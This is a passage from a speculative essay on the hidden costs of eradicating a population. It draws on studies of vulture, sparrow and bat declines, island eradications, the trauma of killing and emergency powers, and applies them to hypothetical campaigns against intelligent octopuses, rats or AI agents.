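Frank and Sudarshan prefer the second figure, a 4.7% rise in the death rate. From it they calculate 104,386 extra deaths a year in a sample with 430 million people. The arithmetic works only if the rise applies to about half of those people, presumably the ones in vulture districts. The total is uncertain because the estimate for the larger set of districts is about half as big and could be zero. The evidence for an effect in urban areas is stronger, which makes sense because people often dumped carcasses on the edges of towns.

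Other evidence suggests that the carcasses contributed to the rise in deaths. Deaths rose more in vulture districts with a lot of livestock, but this pattern did not hold once the researchers allowed for separate changes in each state every year. Faecal bacteria more than doubled in water samples from urban areas in vulture districts, though the monitoring was patchy. Rabies vaccine sales rose sharply after 1996. India did not count stray dogs properly until 2012, so nobody can show that their numbers rose when the vultures died.

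Frank and Sudarshan estimate that using machines instead of vultures to dispose of India's dead cows would cost about $768 million a year. They value the human lives lost because of the vultures' decline at far more, $69.4 billion a year. But few cities had built such machines by 2020, and one in Delhi stood idle for years because nobody brought it any carcasses. The vultures can't recover quickly because they take five years to mature and lay only one or two eggs a year, and because farmers kept using diclofenac illegally after the government banned it for animals in 2006.

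A few thousand vultures survive in India, but the harm came when there were too few to eat the carcasses. Humans who tried and failed to eradicate a population could therefore suffer the same ecological damage as if they had succeeded, and still have survivors to fight.

### The loss of bats in the United States

Since 2006 a fungal disease called white-nose syndrome has killed huge numbers of bats in North America, including many that eat crop pests. Frank (2024) found in *The economic impacts of ecosystem disruptions* that farmers in affected counties used 31.1% more insecticide and that infant mortality there rose by 7.9%. UChicago News puts the toll at more than 1,000 infant deaths.

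The increase in insecticide use is easy to believe, because farmers have an obvious reason to replace the bats. Jones (2020) similarly found that American farmers used about 32% more insecticide after an invasive fruit fly arrived. Einhorn (2024) reports in *Surprising New Research Links Infant Mortality to Crashing Bat Populations* that another study found farmland rents dropped in counties with white-nose syndrome, as one would expect if farming there had become less profitable.

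The link to infant deaths is more disputed. In *Bats, bugs, and babies*, Marx‑Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues (2025) point out that Frank linked the bat disease to both insecticide use and infant deaths, but never tested whether counties that used more insecticide had more infant deaths. They also note that insecticide use kept rising from the fourth to the sixth year after the disease arrived, while the effect on infant deaths shrank between the fourth and fifth. Several of them work on pesticide safety at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment.

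This objection is fair, but it is mainly about how the loss of bats led to infant deaths. If infant deaths rose because the bats died, people were harmed whichever chemical or other cause was responsible. Whether the rise was real matters more. For most single years the margin of error included zero, and the result became statistically significant only when Frank grouped the years in pairs. Grouping years is a normal way to reduce random variation, but it can also make a chance pattern look convincing.

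The timing is also uncertain. Counties typically confirmed the disease about two years after first suspecting it, so Frank moved every county's date two years earlier, although the real delay varied from none to four years. He did allow for drug deaths, economic conditions and changes in crops, according to an article carried by EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, which also acknowledges that a causal link is difficult to prove with certainty. Outside researchers can't easily settle the matter because they have to apply for access to the confidential infant death records.

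Frank also worked on the sparrow and vulture studies, which use much the same method. The three studies are therefore weaker evidence than three by separate teams using different methods would be. Researchers chose these species partly because they had reason to expect harm, so the studies can't show how often the loss of a species hurts people.

### Side effects and recovery on islands

Islands provide a broader record because conservationists have deliberately removed animals from so many of them. Removing a predator can let its prey multiply. On Australia's Macquarie Island, halfway to Antarctica, hunters killed the last cat in 2000 to protect seabirds. Rabbits then multiplied and stripped the steep slopes of plants. In 2009 the ecologist Dana Bergstrom and her colleagues blamed this on the removal of the cats, which had been eating rabbits.

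John Dowding and other researchers replied that this exaggerated the role of the cats. Rangers had also been controlling the rabbits with a virus, which the critics argued had become less effective at about the same time. Because both changes happened close together on one island, researchers can't cleanly separate their effects. Either way, the island needed a second campaign, which cost about 25 million Australian dollars and removed the rabbits, rats and mice together. Australia declared it a success in 2014, and the plants have been growing back.

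Poison can also spread to animals that eat the target. In 2008 a team dropped rat poison from helicopters on Rat Island, in Alaska's Aleutian chain. The rats died, but searchers later found more than 400 dead birds, including about 320 glaucous-winged gulls and 46 bald eagles. Gulls had eaten the bait, and eagles had probably eaten dead or dying gulls. Planners had expected to harm far fewer eagles.

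Rat Island still improved a great deal. Without rats to eat their eggs and chicks, shorebirds returned and ate the snails and limpets that had been grazing on seaweed. Carolyn Kurle and colleagues reported in 2021 that the rocky shore had come to resemble the shores of islands that never had rats. The United States has renamed the island Hawadax, its original Aleut name.

Recoveries like this are much more common than disasters. In a 2016 review, the ecologist Holly Jones and her colleagues found that removing introduced mammals had benefited 236 native species on 181 islands and harmed seven species. Conservationists are probably more likely to record the recovery of a rare bird than the decline of an obscure insect, but that bias is unlikely to fully explain a ratio of more than 30 to 1.

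The island record looks far more encouraging than the studies of sparrows, vultures and bats, mostly because people had brought the eradicated rats and cats to islands where native species had no defence against them. Sparrows, vultures and bats had long lived in the places they vanished from, and other species, including humans, had come to depend on what they did. Octopuses in their home waters would be like the vultures. Rats in most cities are closer to the rats on the islands, so their loss would probably do less ecological damage.

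### Harm to the people who do the killing

Soldiers who kill tend to have worse mental health afterwards than soldiers who don't. Shira Maguen and colleagues studied 2,797 American soldiers returning from Iraq, 40% of whom said they had killed someone or been responsible for a death. Those soldiers reported more post-traumatic stress, alcohol abuse, anger and relationship trouble than others who had seen similar amounts of combat. The study can't prove that killing was the cause, because soldiers who killed may have differed from the others in ways the study didn't measure.

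Killing animals on a large scale can also distress people, even when they think it is necessary. In 2001 Britain killed more than six million farm animals to stop a foot-and-mouth epidemic. Maggie Mort and colleagues asked 54 people in Cumbria, the worst-hit area, to keep weekly diaries for 18 months. The diarists wrote about grief, flashbacks, fear of another disaster and a loss of trust in the authorities. Many had also lost income or watched neighbours lose their herds, so the killing was only part of what upset them.

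These people were mourning cattle and sheep that had never spoken to them. Someone who had to kill octopuses that could beg for their lives might suffer more, perhaps about as much as a soldier who had killed a person. People who killed from a distance might be less affected. Dropping poison into a bay from a helicopter is easier than killing its octopuses by hand, and many people would feel nothing when deleting a file that contains an AI agent. A government could therefore reduce the harm to its own personnel by choosing less direct methods, but these are often the least selective.

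Distress doesn't necessarily stop people from killing. In 2007 Andy Martens and colleagues asked students to drop bugs into a machine that appeared to grind them up, though no bugs died. Among students who saw some similarity between themselves and bugs, those who had to kill more at first went on to kill more when they could set their own pace. The researchers suggest that people kill again partly to justify what they have already done. If so, the first attack on a population that resembled us could make later attacks more likely, though a laboratory experiment with bugs is very different from a war.

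### Harm to the societies around the killing

A mass killing can damage a society for generations. Daron Acemoglu, Tarek Hassan and James Robinson (2011) studied Russian cities where the Nazis murdered or drove out Jewish residents during the Second World War. The cities hit hardest by the Holocaust grew less over the following decades and had worse economic and political outcomes after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many of the victims had been doctors, teachers and other professionals, and the economists suggest that the murders left the middle class smaller long afterwards.

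They warn that they can't rule out other causes. The war destroyed cities unevenly, and the places with large Jewish communities may have differed in other ways. Their study also covers the places where the victims had lived, while most of the killers came from an occupying power. It is therefore better evidence about losing a group who did skilled work than about what happens to a society that commits a massacre.

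If members of a newly intelligent population worked among humans, as Čapek's newts do, eradicating them would remove workers whom people had come to rely on. Eradicating a wild population with no part in the economy would not have this effect, although anyone who had hoped to trade with it would lose the chance.

Governments fighting a hidden enemy also tend to give themselves new powers and may keep them for a long time. After bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people in 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in a few days. It renewed the law in one form or another for more than 25 years, then replaced it with a permanent one. The US Congress authorised force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001, and presidents later used that authorisation to fight Islamic State, a group that broke with al-Qaeda.

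A war against a hidden population would make emergency powers unusually hard to end. Many such powers do end, and those that end on time get less attention, but a search that finds no survivors can't prove that there are none, so officials could always argue that the danger remained. Inspectors might want the right to enter any home if the enemy were rats, or to search any computer for copies of AI agents. People would lose some privacy even if the searches never found another member of the population.

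### What people in a coastal town or a city would lose

A war on octopuses would probably first hurt people who make their living from the sea. Octopuses eat crabs, clams and other shellfish, and seals, dolphins and large fish eat octopuses. If octopuses disappeared, crabs might multiply and eat young farmed clams, while seals might take more of the fish that people want to catch. Some fishers could gain from having more crabs to sell. Nobody can say which effect would be larger without studying the specific coast, and the answer could differ from one bay to the next.

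The weapons might do more damage than the loss of the octopuses. No known poison kills only octopuses, so poisoning them would also kill fish and shellfish, and people might refuse to buy any that survived. A town that fed itself partly by fishing would then need food from elsewhere. As China's famine showed, a government that believes its campaign is going well may send too little food, or even take food away.

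Killing rats in a city would have benefits, because rats spoil food and carry disease. But killing many without killing all of them could make the survivors more dangerous. Michael Lee and colleagues found in Vancouver that rats on blocks where people had been trapping became more likely to carry the bacteria that cause leptospirosis, a disease humans can catch. Trapping may have broken up family groups and led the surviving rats to mix and fight more. Fleas also leave dead rats to look for other hosts, which can spread plague if the fleas carry it. Poison would also kill some of the owls, hawks and pets that ate poisoned rats.

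Hidden damage also affects the decision to go to war. In the earlier example of preventive war, humans did better by attacking if the war would destroy 20% of what both sides wanted, but not if it would destroy 40%. Leaders who counted the soldiers and the poison but forgot the insects, carcasses and lost fish could start a war they would have avoided if they had known how much it would destroy.

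Nobody can calculate in advance all the damage that drastic measures against a newly intelligent population would do. Its members might eat different food from their ancestors, farm the seabed or keep other animals away, so even a good study of ordinary octopuses could mislead. The studies of sparrows, vultures and bats all measured losses afterwards, and each relied on a comparison with similar places that lost fewer animals. A war across a whole ocean might leave no such places. Researchers could learn more beforehand by removing octopuses from a few small reefs and watching what happened, but removing octopuses that were already intelligent would itself be an attack.
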